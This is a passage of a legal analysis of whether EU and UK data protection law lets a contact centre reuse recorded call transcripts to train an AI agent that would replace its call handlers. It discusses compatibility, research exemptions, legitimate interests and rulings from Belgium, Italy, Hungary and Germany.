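2. **The relationship is one of dependence.** The call handlers could not refuse recording, and a message about quality and training gave them no reason to expect this use.
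3. **Job loss is a serious consequence.** The AI agent puts most of the 300 jobs in doubt. Article 6(4) refers to "possible consequences", so the call handlers do not have to prove that they will be dismissed.
4. **The usual safeguards do not prevent it.** Encryption and masking protect people from exposure. An AI agent trained on perfectly masked transcripts would still take over the calls.

The nature of the data adds little, at least for the call handlers. The conclusion is that the centre may not use the existing transcripts for this purpose without consent or a law that allows it. Because the test involves weighing everything together, the premises do not logically prove the conclusion, and an employer could concede one or two of them and still win on the rest.

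The fourth premise depends on which safeguards the employer offers. Article 6(4) mentions encryption and pseudonymisation only as examples, so an employer could also offer a guarantee against compulsory redundancy, or retraining that leads to a job. Such a guarantee would help the employer's case more than encryption or pseudonymisation would, because it addresses the harm that the call handlers fear.

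#### Better service as the same purpose

An employer can reply that its purpose never changed, because it recorded calls to improve service and an AI agent that answers at once also improves service. On this view, replacing call handlers serves the same purpose as coaching them.

But almost any two uses share a purpose if described generally enough. Selling the transcripts and spending the money on a better phone system would also improve service. The Court in Digi required a specific link, which rules out such reasoning.

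The objection is stronger for callers. They rang to get a problem solved, and a system that solves such problems faster is close to what they wanted. In Digi, too, the company's reuse of data benefited the people it came from. The same transcript could therefore pass the test for the caller's half and fail it for the call handler's. That wouldn't help the centre much, because it needs the call handler's half to teach the AI agent what to say.

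#### The small contribution of each employee

A better objection is that reusing one call handler's data seems to have no consequence for that person. The handler's 6,700 transcripts are a third of one per cent of the archive. If the centre left them out, the AI agent would work just as well and the handler would still lose the job.

But under Article 6(4), the centre must consider the consequences of "the intended further processing", and it intends to process the whole archive through one decision rather than 300. If it could ignore each person's calls because the other 299 people's calls were enough, it could ignore everyone's, and job losses would not count in the test even if the archive had made them possible. The objection also fails when engineers work from a few dozen of the best calls, as Kaewtawee and colleagues did, because one person's calls could then matter a great deal.

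The employer can strengthen the objection by applying it to the whole archive. If the centre could buy a ready-made AI agent next month that needed none of its transcripts, workers would lose their jobs whether or not the centre reused anyone's records.

Call handlers could answer that if the archive makes a difference, it contributes to the job losses, and if it makes none, the centre has no good reason to use it. This answer is good but incomplete, because the archive might make the AI agent more accurate or more polite without affecting how many jobs disappear. The consequences for call handlers would then be small, and callers would benefit.

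If the centre would otherwise change its notice and collect enough new calls within a few months, reusing the old archive only makes the call handlers lose their jobs a few months sooner. Those months still matter to them, and in that time they would at least know what the recordings were for and could object or bargain before the system existed.

So the third premise depends on what the employer would do without the archive, which outsiders rarely know. The employer knows or can find out, and since it has to demonstrate compliance, it should have to produce the evidence. A business plan that attributes the savings to "our unique call data" would weaken the employer's case.

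#### Whether job loss counts, and former employees

An employer may also argue that data protection law protects people from the misuse of information about them, and that protecting their jobs is a matter for employment law. Most of the Working Party's examples of harm do involve someone learning or deciding something about an individual, whereas an AI agent could take over the work of a call centre without revealing anything about anyone.

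The wording of Article 6(4) favours the call handlers because it refers to consequences "for data subjects", the people whose data it is, without limiting the kind of consequence. Recital 75 also lists significant economic disadvantage among the harms that processing can cause. But the GDPR would not apply if an employer automated a job without using personal data. The argument against use C can therefore directly protect only the records, and it protects the jobs only to the extent that the employer needs those records to automate them.

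Many of the centre's transcripts record former employees, who no longer have a job there to lose. Current staff could lose their jobs, but they are not the people in those transcripts. If the centre trained the AI agent only on former employees' calls, the third premise would lose most of its force, although the weak link and the original lack of choice would remain. Taken literally, the test might then allow the centre to replace its staff with a system trained on their predecessors' calls.

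The argument is convincing when the centre uses current employees' calls, the archive makes replacing them substantially faster or cheaper, and the centre does not protect their jobs. It is much weaker if the centre would automate at the same pace without the archive, gives a credible job guarantee, or uses only calls by people who have left.

### Whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis

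Passing the compatibility test may not be enough, because it is disputed whether a compatible use also needs its own legal basis. The dispute comes from Recital 50, under which a compatible use requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". Read literally, this means a centre that recorded calls on the basis of legitimate interests could build the assistance tool on the same basis without a new justification.

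The opposite view relies on Article 6(1), which, unlike a recital, is binding and makes no exception for compatible uses. In Digi the CJEU repeated that any processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 and satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. But it did not explain what that means for a compatible new use, and Lexxion, in a note on the judgment, regrets that the Court left open what kind of legal ground is needed.

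The two can be reconciled if the original legal basis carries over only when it fits the new use. Suppose a law requires a bank to record calls about investments. That obligation is the bank's legal basis for recording, but it does not cover training an assistance tool, because the bank can obey the law without one. The problem is subtler when the basis is legitimate interests. When the contact centre weighed its interest in coaching against the interests of its call handlers, it had no reason to consider software. If the old basis carried over, nobody would weigh the call handlers' interests against the interest in training software.

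The safer course is to identify a legal basis for every new use. The Working Party treated compatibility and legal basis as requirements that a controller must meet together, and added that finding a new legal basis does not make an incompatible use lawful.

### Notice of the new purpose

Article 13(3) requires a controller to tell people about a new purpose, even a compatible one, before using their data for it. For 300 current call handlers, an email would be enough if it clearly explained what the software was for.

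Reaching everyone else is harder. Most callers appear in the archive only once or twice, so two million transcripts probably involve at least a million callers, as well as former employees whose addresses the centre may have lost. Hogan Lovells' *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026) notes that Article 13(3) has no express exception for disproportionate effort, unlike the rules for data that a controller obtained from someone else. A centre that cannot contact the callers therefore has a real problem, which it could avoid by using new recordings.

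Although notice does not make an incompatible use compatible, it gives people a chance to object before training starts. That is much more useful than finding out afterwards, when their calls may already have shaped the model.

### Whether training a model is research or statistics

Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller adopts appropriate safeguards. If building a replacement system counts as research, the employer can skip the five factors of the compatibility test and does not have to address the argument about job loss there.

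The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party in 2018, published draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026. Its factsheet, *Scientific research* (2026), confirms that genuine research needs no compatibility test, though it still needs a legal basis and safeguards. The EDPB lists six signs of genuine research: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project that meets all six normally qualifies. According to Hogan Lovells, a project may still qualify if it meets fewer, but the controller has to explain why.

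Commercial research can qualify, and the standard example is a drug company's clinical trial. A retailer's analysis of sales to plan its marketing does not qualify. According to LexBlog, another example in the draft excludes research "solely concerned with furthering" commercial interests. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's own institutions, took a stricter view and wanted to exclude research that served primarily private interests. McCann FitzGerald's *What counts as ‘scientific research’ under the GDPR?* explains that the EDPB did not fully adopt this condition.

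The contact centre's AI agent would do badly on these criteria. Its engineers may work methodically, but management has told them what to build, they will probably keep the results to themselves, and the aim is to answer this company's calls more cheaply. The EDPB asks organisations whether they are contributing to general knowledge or carrying out "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

Published industry research is harder to classify. Laskar and colleagues worked methodically and shared their findings, so their work on Dialpad's transcripts meets several of the criteria. The presumption might cover their study, but it would not automatically cover a product that used the same workflows, because it applies only to research. Under the interpretation in Sidley's *Scientific Research and the GDPR* (2026), a company that moves from research to a product needs a compatibility assessment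 for the product.

The draft offers little help with that transition. Manab (2026), a doctoral researcher in Madrid, complains in *Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data for Scientific Research* that the draft's only AI example concerns a start-up checking an existing model for bias, and that the EDPB never addresses whether training a large model on personal data is research. Manab also objects that a company can compensate for a lack of independence with an ethics review, which does not make it independent. The draft also does not require a company to reconsider when a research project becomes a commercial one. This last gap probably matters most to employers, since a pilot project can look like research until it starts taking calls.

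The Working Party accepted that "statistical purposes" could include commercial analysis, such as market research. Counting how many callers ring about late deliveries would fit. A voice AI agent is not a statistical result in any ordinary sense, even if its weights are only numbers that summarise patterns in many calls, because the centre builds it to hold conversations. Recital 162 also excludes using the results for measures or decisions about particular people. An employer that plans redundancies around the system's performance would at least come close to doing that.

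### The rules in the United Kingdom

Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed Article 6(4) from the UK GDPR and put the test into a new Article 8A. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* (2026). The five factors are nearly the same, but the third now concerns the nature of the processing instead of the nature of the data.

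Parliament also settled the dispute over Recital 50 for the UK with a new Article 5(3), which provides that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had already begun telling organisations in October 2022 to consider whether a new purpose needs a new legal basis, according to its *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*.

Article 8A lists purposes that automatically count as compatible, including research, and an annex adds others. The headings in the ICO's *Compatibility and the reuse of personal information* (2026) show that the annex covers purposes such as emergencies, crime, taxation and safeguarding vulnerable people. Training AI models is not among them, so a UK contact centre would normally have to use the factors to assess compatibility.

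According to the ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse of personal information?*, a new purpose is probably incompatible if it is very different from the original, would be unexpected, or would have an "unjustified impact" on people. Training the voice AI agent is very different from coaching and, for older recordings, unexpected. Employers will argue that lower costs and shorter queues justify the impact. The ICO adds that an organisation will probably need consent if its new purpose is incompatible.

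Under Article 8A, a UK company that originally recorded callers with their consent can put the recordings to very few new uses without asking them again, and research is not one of those uses. A company that relied on legitimate interests can still argue that a new use is compatible with the original purpose. Employers seldom ask call handlers for consent, so the handlers get the weaker protection.

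In *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation that set out its emerging views, the ICO also said that a developer who reuses training data for another model must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. A key factor is what people could reasonably expect when the processing of their data began. The ICO expects the assessment to be easier where the developer has a direct relationship with those people. An employer has a direct relationship with its call handlers and can easily inform them, but that relationship also makes it hard for them to refuse.

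The ICO regards developing a model and developing an application based on it as separate purposes. If the contact centre fine-tuned a model for the assistance tool and later used the same model in a voice AI agent, it would need a new assessment for the agent, even if it had not recorded another call.

The UK research rules are looser than the EDPB's draft. They cover any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial technological development. As an example of research, the ICO's draft guidance *What is research related processing?* (2026) describes a company that studies why its face-matching software is less accurate for some groups and uses the findings to train a better algorithm. A speech company investigating why its software misunderstands certain accents could argue that its work also qualifies.

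The contact centre would find it harder. The ICO excludes work that "merely customises existing technology", unless it is genuinely unclear whether the customisation is possible, and purely commercial uncertainty does not count. Fine-tuning an existing model on call transcripts is now a well-known technique. The centre may be unsure whether customers will tolerate the result, but that uncertainty is commercial.

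Even a technically ambitious project would have to meet the statutory safeguards. As Privacy Laws & Business (2026) explains, the research must not be likely to cause substantial damage or distress to the people concerned, and, outside approved medical research, nobody may use it to make decisions about them. If losing a job counts as substantial damage, a UK employer could not use the research shortcut for a project likely to put its call handlers out of work, which is when they have most reason to object.

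## What regulators and courts have decided about reuse

Regulators and courts have ruled on reuse similar to the invented contact centre's plan to build a voice AI agent from its transcripts. The Belgian regulator has ruled on a bank that trained models on its customers' payments. The Hungarian regulator has fined a bank for running AI analysis on its service calls, and Germany's highest labour court has awarded damages to a man whose employer used his data to test new software. None of these cases concerned a system meant to replace the people whose data it used, so each is only a partial guide to the centre's plan.

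### The Belgian bank that trained models on payments

In September 2019 a Belgian bank wrote to its customers about a new service offering personalised discounts on other companies' products. Customers would get the discounts only if they consented. To offer them, the bank first had to train models on customers' payment data, and for that it relied on legitimate interests instead of consent. One customer objected the day after the letter was dated and complained to the regulator in January 2020.

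He argued that he had given the bank his data so it could carry out his payments, and that marketing other companies' products was an entirely different purpose. He also thought his right to object had come too late to be much use. The bank had changed its privacy statement three weeks before it wrote to him. After accepting his objection, it needed another month to stop using his data, by which time it could have finished the models.

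In Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 46/2024 du 15 mars 2024* (2024), the regulator's litigation chamber agreed with him that training the models was a new purpose, because the bank had not mentioned it when the customer relationship began. The bank's privacy statements of 2017 and February 2019 allowed some commercial reuse of payment data, but only for banking and insurance; the September 2019 statement allowed reuse beyond these. The chamber held that a customer who uses a bank to make payments could not reasonably expect it to train models for selling products unrelated to banking, so the new use was incompatible with the original one.

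The chamber relied mainly on the customer's expectations and how different the two purposes were, and did not go through all five factors in turn. By the same reasoning, training the contact centre's AI agent would probably be incompatible with the original purpose of coaching.

The bank also argued that building models was research or statistics and therefore automatically compatible with the original purpose. The chamber rejected this because the final aim was purely commercial, and gave publication in scientific journals as an example of an aim that would have counted. An employer that calls its AI agent a research project would get the same answer in Belgium.

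#### Incompatible but lawful

The chamber's finding that the use was incompatible favoured the customer. But it then decided that legitimate interests gave the bank a separate legal basis for that use, and concluded that the use was lawful. Clark (2024), in *Bank’s use of transaction data to train discount models complied with GDPR*, reported the outcome as a finding that the bank had not breached the GDPR at all.

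The chamber reasonably inferred from Recital 50 that an incompatible use needs its own legal basis, but it also inferred that having one is enough, which does not follow. A controller can go ahead with an incompatible use only with consent or under certain public-interest laws. The Working Party had already rejected the idea that any other legal basis could make such a use lawful.

If the chamber were right, a company that failed the compatibility test would only have to show a legal basis for the new use, which cautious lawyers already advise even for compatible uses. Purpose limitation would then add almost nothing to the rules on legal basis. A contact centre in Belgium could cite the decision in its favour, but the decision does not bind regulators elsewhere, and a centre that relied on this reasoning alone to build its AI agent would be taking a considerable risk.

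#### Why the bank won the balance

The chamber applied the usual three conditions for legitimate interests. It found that the bank had a legitimate commercial interest, since other banks offered similar discounts, and that the models were necessary, because the bank could not personalise anything without them. It decided the third condition, the balance between the bank's interests and the customer's, by considering the training of the models separately from their use.

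The chamber found that the training itself had an extremely small effect on the customer. The bank had to remove as many identifiers as possible and could never try to re-identify anyone. It passed no customer data to other companies, and the file contained no evidence that it used sensitive data such as health information. The bank said that the finished models contained no personal data, and the chamber had no evidence to the contrary. Customers could object to the training, and the models would affect them afterwards only if they signed up for discounts.

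The chamber's findings about the customer's expectations are in some tension. When it assessed compatibility, it held that he could not have expected the bank to train such models, but when it balanced the interests, it held that training was within his normal expectations unless he objected. This seems to be because the first finding concerned training to which he could not object. But the bank did let him object, so it is difficult to see why the use was incompatible.

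#### What changes when the people are employees

The bank's separation of training from use worked because each customer could still decide whether to sign up for discounts. Customers who never signed up lost nothing when the bank trained a model on their payments. Call handlers would have no such choice about the AI agent (use C). Once it worked, management would decide whether to switch it on, and a call handler who objected would lose the work anyway.

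The assistance tool (use B) is closer to the bank's service. The centre could let each call handler choose whether to see suggested replies, but a handler could not stop colleagues from using suggestions drawn from that handler's calls. Giving the transcripts to the vendor (use D) is further from the bank's service, because the chamber relied on the data staying inside the bank.

The right to object also does less for an employee. The bank customer's objection stopped his data from going into the models, which was all he wanted for himself, but a call handler who objected would still face the same threat to their job.

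Removing identifiers, which helped the bank, would not protect jobs either. The chamber considered the effect on the customer small, but the effect on call handlers would be large, and legitimate interests would be much harder to establish.

The bank argued that the customer no longer had any interest in complaining, because it had already removed his data and adjusted its models. The chamber replied that it was enough that the bank had used his data. This procedural point would help former call handlers in Belgium, because an employer could not expect to end a complaint simply by removing someone's calls from the next version of its training set.

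But the chamber decided the case more than four years after the complaint. The customer could wait that long without serious harm. In the same time, a contact centre could build an AI agent, move most of its calls to it and dismiss the staff whose recordings the regulator was still considering.

### The Italian warning about newspaper archives

In November 2024 the Italian regulator, the Garante, formally warned GEDI, then the publisher of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, about supplying its archives to OpenAI under an agreement the two companies had made that September. Newspaper archives contain personal details about millions of people, including their health and their dealings with the criminal courts.

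The Garante considered that GEDI's impact assessment did not adequately analyse the legal basis on which a publisher could license this data to another company to train its algorithms. It also thought that GEDI had not done enough to inform the people in the articles and could not guarantee their rights, particularly the right to object. A warning concerns processing that an organisation plans, so the Garante did not find that GEDI had broken the law.

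The nearest equivalent at the contact centre is use D. The centre's position would be worse than GEDI's in some respects, because the newspapers had already published their articles, whereas call handlers and callers thought their conversations were private. But the centre can easily write to its 300 current call handlers, while GEDI could hardly trace everyone its newspapers had ever mentioned.

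### Budapest Bank and the analysis of service calls

The Hungarian case involved the same kind of recordings as the contact centre's. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and each night software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated how the customer had felt. The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees decided whom to ring back, according to the regulator's summary, published as EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. The software also measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to a law firm's account, Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

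The bank's privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice*. It contained nothing of substance about voice analysis. Lewis Silkin reports that the bank defended the omission by saying an explanation would have made the introduction to each call too long.

In February 2022 the regulator fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), a record according to its annual report (NAIH, 2023). The breaches included Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, and Article 6(4), on compatibility. The summary lists both without giving separate reasons. The most likely explanation is that customers could not tell from the phrase "quality assurance" that software would judge their emotions. If so, the case is a direct warning to any employer whose recorded message mentions only quality and training.

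#### Why the balancing failed

The bank relied on legitimate interests in keeping its customers and making its internal operations more efficient. According to CMS, the bank did not separate the processing for each aim in either its notice or its written balancing test. This made proper balancing impossible. Calling back an angry customer mainly affects the customer, who may even welcome it, whereas measuring efficiency mainly affects the employee. An employer that assesses both aims together can use the benefit to one person to excuse the harm to another.

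The bank also did not really examine whether the analysis was proportionate. It played down serious risks, and its balancing test left out people's rights to be informed and to object. Objecting was technically impossible, and the bank knew this when it planned the system. Its impact assessment had concluded that the processing was high-risk, but the bank did not put the safeguards into practice.

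DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) notes that the regulator also criticised the software for failing to predict customers' emotions accurately. It is hard to defend a tool as necessary for a purpose it does not achieve. The regulator thought AI should assess people's emotional state only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

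An AI agent that handles calls well is easier to justify as a suitable means of answering the telephone than one that constantly misunderstands people, but the better it works, the more jobs it threatens. So although poor performance helped to defeat the bank's case, call handlers cannot count on it to defeat their employer's.

#### What it meant for the call handlers

The bank also used the results to rate its employees' work and make them more efficient. Lewis Silkin reports that the bank analysed employees' voices to measure performance without a system to protect them, which further weakened its claim to legitimate interests.

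The regulator's order treated customers and employees differently. It told the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the law. For employees, according to Lewis Silkin, the bank had to limit the processing to what its purpose required and inform them properly. The bank could therefore keep using software to assess call handlers if it could justify the amount of data it used.

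The regulator did not hold that AI analysis of recorded calls is always unlawful. CMS thought the regulator was hinting that only informed and freely given consent could make analysis like the bank's lawful. An employer would find it difficult to meet that standard with its own staff.

The bank searched its recordings for unhappy customers, and the published accounts do not mention it training a model on them. The call handlers risked a bad rating, which is a smaller harm than losing their jobs to a machine. The decision shows that a balancing test gives an employer little protection when it is written to justify a system the employer has already decided to run, but it does not establish that an employer may never train an AI agent on old calls.

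#### The ban on inferring employees' emotions

Since February 2025 the bank's rating of its call handlers would also have had to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot avoid the ban by arguing that its interests outweigh those of its staff, as it can under the GDPR's legitimate interests basis, or by getting employees' consent.

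The European Commission's guidelines on the ban use call centres as an example. A centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not prevent it from tracking customers' anger or impatience. The GDPR would therefore still govern Budapest Bank's nightly list of dissatisfied customers. A system that analyses both sides of a call would have to separate the voices reliably and exclude the call handler's.

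The Commission reads the ban as applying to software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, but not to sentiment analysis of a written transcript. This leaves a large gap in contact centres, where an employer can discard the audio and have software judge from the text whether a call handler sounded impatient. The filter that Pachtrachai and colleagues used to select polite transcripts for their AI agent worked on text, so the ban would probably not have covered it.

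An employer that selected calls for training by how calm its call handlers sounded would be more likely to break the ban in Article 5(1)(f). The ban would not stop an employer from training a replacement system on calls chosen by another measure, such as whether the customer rang again. It also does not apply in the UK, where union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related scores could affect workers' pay.

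### The German employee and the Workday test

The German case is the only one of these in which an employee complained. He had worked for a dental technology company since 1984, most recently as a programmer, and chaired its works council. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) sets out the facts in its *Vorlagebeschluss (EuGH) vom 22. September 2022* (2022), the order referring the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

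The company kept its personnel data in SAP software, which it used for payroll among other things. In 2017 its American parent group planned to introduce Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, in all its businesses. Between 24 April and 18 May the company copied the claimant's data from SAP to a server in the United States to fill the new system.

Only on 3 July did the company and the works council sign a works agreement, a binding written agreement between an employer and a works council, allowing Workday to run provisionally. An annex listed the data the company could transfer:

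- staff number, name and telephone number;
- the dates on which the employee had joined the company and the group;
- place of work and the name of the company;
- work telephone number and email address.

The company had also sent the claimant's salary, home address, date of birth, marital status, social insurance number and tax number.

During the test, the agreement also barred the company from using Workday for appraisals, recruitment, dismissals or pay, or to monitor individuals' performance. The company could produce reports only for testing. The parties extended the agreement several times before settling on a permanent one in January 2019.

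The claimant sued in January 2018, at first mainly to find out what data about him was in Workday. By the time the case reached the Federal Labour Court, only a claim for damages remained, which he put at €3,000. It covered the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to the end of March 2019. The company had copied the data a year before that period began but was still processing it in Workday.

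The employee argued that SAP already did everything his employment required, and that invented "dummy" data would have been enough to test the new system. He also argued that even if the company needed real data, it had sent more than the works agreement allowed. He added that an employee cannot see what a group of companies does with his data, and that someone might use it to build a profile of him. The company replied that the agreement and German law authorised the processing, and that fearing harm was not the same as suffering it.

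#### The ruling of the Court of Justice

German law allows an employer to process employees' data on the basis of a collective agreement, including a works agreement. The Federal Labour Court asked whether such an agreement also had to meet the GDPR's general requirements and, if so, how closely judges should review what the employer and the works council had agreed.

In December 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *MK v K GmbH* on Article 88 of the GDPR, which lets member states and collective agreements set more specific rules for employment. The Court held that these rules must protect employees and cannot be used to avoid the controller's other duties. Processing under a works agreement must therefore still comply with Article 5, which contains purpose limitation, Article 6 on legal basis, and Article 9 on sensitive data.

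The Court accepted that employers and works councils usually know better than a judge what a workplace needs. But it would not let them make "compromises, on the basis of economic or practical considerations" that improperly weaken employees' protection. National courts must be able to fully review whether the processing is necessary, and must disregard any part of an agreement that does not meet the required standard.

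A works council might well want to let a contact centre train an AI agent on its existing transcripts in exchange for three years without compulsory redundancies. That guarantee could help the centre under the compatibility test. But even if the works council agreed, a single call handler could still go to court, and the judge would have to decide independently whether the centre needed the transcripts and could lawfully use them.

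#### Two hundred euros

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) gave its final judgment, *8 AZR 209/21*, on 8 May 2025. It awarded the claimant €200 plus interest, dismissed the rest of his claim, and ordered him to pay fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of the two appeals and all the costs of the first trial. According to CMS's *EuGH*, a German commentary on the case, the judges held that the processing had not been necessary and compensated him for his loss of control over the data.

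According to the headnotes in Betriebs-Berater (2025), a German business law journal, the claimant did not win every point. An employer may sometimes test software with real personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, if dummy data would not serve the purpose of the test. But where a works agreement gives a complete list of the permitted data, a court cannot normally assume that transferring any other data was necessary.

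So a works agreement can more easily narrow what an employer may do than widen it. If the contact centre's works council had agreed to a closed list of uses for call recordings, the centre would find it hard to claim later that it needed them for something else. The headnote concerns lists of data, not purposes, but the reasoning should carry over, because an employer that has agreed what it needs will struggle to argue that it needs more.

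The centre's engineers can often test a finished AI agent with invented callers, as Pachtrachai and colleagues did, and the rule about dummy data would then make real transcripts difficult to justify. Real transcripts may be easier to justify for training, because the engineers want to capture how experienced call handlers solve problems and invented conversations may not show this. The centre would at least have to explain why a ready-made AI agent, or new calls recorded under an honest notice, would not be enough.

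The judges decided the Workday case on necessity and did not have to apply the compatibility test. No jobs were at stake either, because the company was changing its personnel software and had no plan to automate the claimant's programming. The case is still useful to call handlers because it establishes that an employee can recover damages for losing control of data in a software project without proving that anyone misused the data.

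But the German claimant received only €200, after waiting more than seven years. If a court awarded the same amount to each of the centre's 300 call handlers, the centre would pay €60,000, less than a tenth of Budapest Bank's fine. The €200 reflects the harm in one case, so a call handler who lost a job through unlawful reuse could claim more, but would have to prove that the reuse caused the loss. An order that stopped the centre from using the transcripts before the AI agent was ready would be worth far more to call handlers than damages on that scale.

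## Legitimate interests as the legal basis for training

A regulator deciding whether to stop the contact centre from training its AI agent would consider the legal basis as well as compatibility. The centre would most likely claim legitimate interests, because the other five grounds in Article 6(1) of the GDPR fit badly. It has no legal obligation to build an AI agent, doesn't need one to protect anyone's life, and, as a private company, has no public task to perform. It can also carry out its employment contracts without training software on the calls. To rely on consent, it would need agreement from 300 employees who cannot easily refuse and from perhaps a million callers.

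Legitimate interests would matter most for new calls. If the centre changed its message and openly recorded calls to build a voice AI agent (use C), no compatibility test would apply and the plan would depend on the legal basis. For the two million existing transcripts, the centre has to pass the compatibility test and have a legal basis, unless its regulator follows the Belgian chamber and treats a legal basis as enough.

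The main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested. It sets out three conditions for regulators to check. The controller must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The opinion does not examine the compatibility test.

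### Whether saving wages is a legitimate interest

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, precisely described, and "real and present, not speculative". One of the EDPB's examples is developing a conversational agent to assist users, which matches the centre's plan almost exactly, at least from the caller's side.

Saving wages is probably a legitimate interest too. In October 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to the law. An employer may lawfully automate a job, so its interest in paying fewer people is hard to exclude at this stage.

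The requirement of precision is harder to meet. A centre that keeps transcripts because it might want an AI agent one day has only a speculative interest. If it cites "better service" in its assessment but tells its board how many posts it will cut, it has not described the interest it is really pursuing. The EDPB notes that a precise description makes the benefits and risks easier to see. An employer that writes "to answer 70% of calls without staff" meets the requirement, but also gives its call handlers evidence they can use in the balancing test.

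### Whether the centre needs the transcripts

Processing is necessary if it would achieve the purpose and a less intrusive method would not. According to the EDPB, using personal data is unnecessary if a model that involves no personal data could also achieve the purpose. Regulators should also look closely at the amount of data.

It is unclear how good the alternative must be. The EDPB refers to alternatives that work "just as effectively", but in a footnote it quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought it enough for the alternative "to perform adequately", in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents. Under the adviser's stricter reading of necessity, the centre could not justify using the transcripts if an AI agent built without them would be good enough to put into service. If the alternative must be just as effective, the centre could keep using the transcripts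 by showing that they let the agent handle a few more calls.

Fewer transcripts would almost certainly be enough. The 40 or so calls that gave Kaewtawee and colleagues' telesales agent its style would be 0.002% of the centre's archive. A selection that small would leave out most of the 300 call handlers but rely heavily on the calls of a few of the best, and the EDPB wants regulators to consider the volume of data per person as well as the total.

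Written procedures are the obvious place to start, because the centre already has manuals and its supervisors could write down how they want the AI agent to deal with a late delivery or a disputed bill. But procedures tend to leave out what experienced call handlers do without thinking, such as noticing that a caller has misunderstood the question. The telesales agent was weak at handling objections even though its developers had worked from real calls, so manuals alone might well be inadequate for difficult conversations.

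Synthetic dialogues, which a language model invents, are less intrusive only if the model works from manuals or general knowledge. If it rewrites real calls, the centre has still processed those calls. Conversations that call handlers act out, knowing what the recordings are for, might be a better substitute. An employer deals with its staff directly every day, and the EDPB observes that less intrusive methods may depend on whether the controller has such direct contact. In the tennis case, the Court noted that the association could have asked its members beforehand.

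So the centre could probably justify using hundreds or thousands of masked calls if it first tried the alternatives and recorded what they lacked, but it would struggle to justify using two million.

### Job loss in the balance

Use C is most likely to fail at the balancing test. The EDPB lists control over one's own data, financial interests and socioeconomic interests among the interests that an AI model may affect. It also mentions the right to engage in work under Article 15 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, with the example of a model that preselects job applications. Its examples do not include losing one's work to the model, but the lists are not exhaustive.

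An employer has an argument here that it lacks under the compatibility test. Article 6(1)(f) refers to interests and rights "which require protection of personal data", whereas Article 6(4) refers simply to consequences for data subjects. The employer can argue that a worker's interest in keeping a job doesn't count under Article 6(1)(f), because it requires an employment contract, not data protection. This is a serious textual argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's approach. The EDPB tells regulators to consider further consequences of the processing, including material damage, and many financial interests have little to do with keeping information private. Most regulators would probably follow the EDPB, but a court might not.

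The employer could also separate training from use, as the Belgian bank did, and argue that training harms nobody's job and that the AI agent no longer needs the call handlers' data once it is answering calls. The EDPB distinguishes the two phases, but it says that if the developer already knows how it will use the model, that context should inform the purpose of development. A company developing a general-purpose model may not know what customers will do with it, but the contact centre knows it is building an AI agent to answer its own phones.

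The likelihood of harm also counts, so a job guarantee would help the centre's case here, as it would under the compatibility test. Evidence that callers benefit, for example from shorter queues, would also help, because the EDPB accepts that benefits to data subjects can support the controller's case. However, callers' benefits do not compensate the call handlers.

### What call handlers could expect

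Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, the assessment of legitimate interests takes into account what people could reasonably expect when and where the controller collected their data. A call handler recorded in 2016 could not have expected the recordings to be used to train an AI replacement. One who joined in 2026 has probably read about AI agents and may suspect that the employer wants one, but suspecting this is different from having been told. It would be odd if widespread anxiety about automation made this training easier to justify.

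The EDPB considers that neither meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements nor including a passage in a privacy policy is enough in itself to make people expect the processing, although leaving out information can make it unexpected. It also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. A call centre that reused its whole archive to improve an AI agent would have much the same problem.

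If the balancing test goes against the controller, the controller can add safeguards, but only those beyond what the law already requires count. The EDPB suggests replacing names with false ones, waiting a reasonable time between assembling the training data and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. The list is not exhaustive, so a job guarantee could also count.

Under current law, a call centre that trained on its old archive and planned to dismiss most of the recorded staff would probably fail the balancing test. It could probably pass if it used a small selection of newly recorded calls, offered a real opt-out and protected jobs. In cases between these two, careful regulators could reach different conclusions.

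### The right to object

Under Article 21, people can object to a controller using their data on the basis of legitimate interests, on grounds relating to "their particular situation". The controller must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. It must tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information. Under Article 18, someone who objects can also require the controller to restrict its use of their data while it considers the objection.

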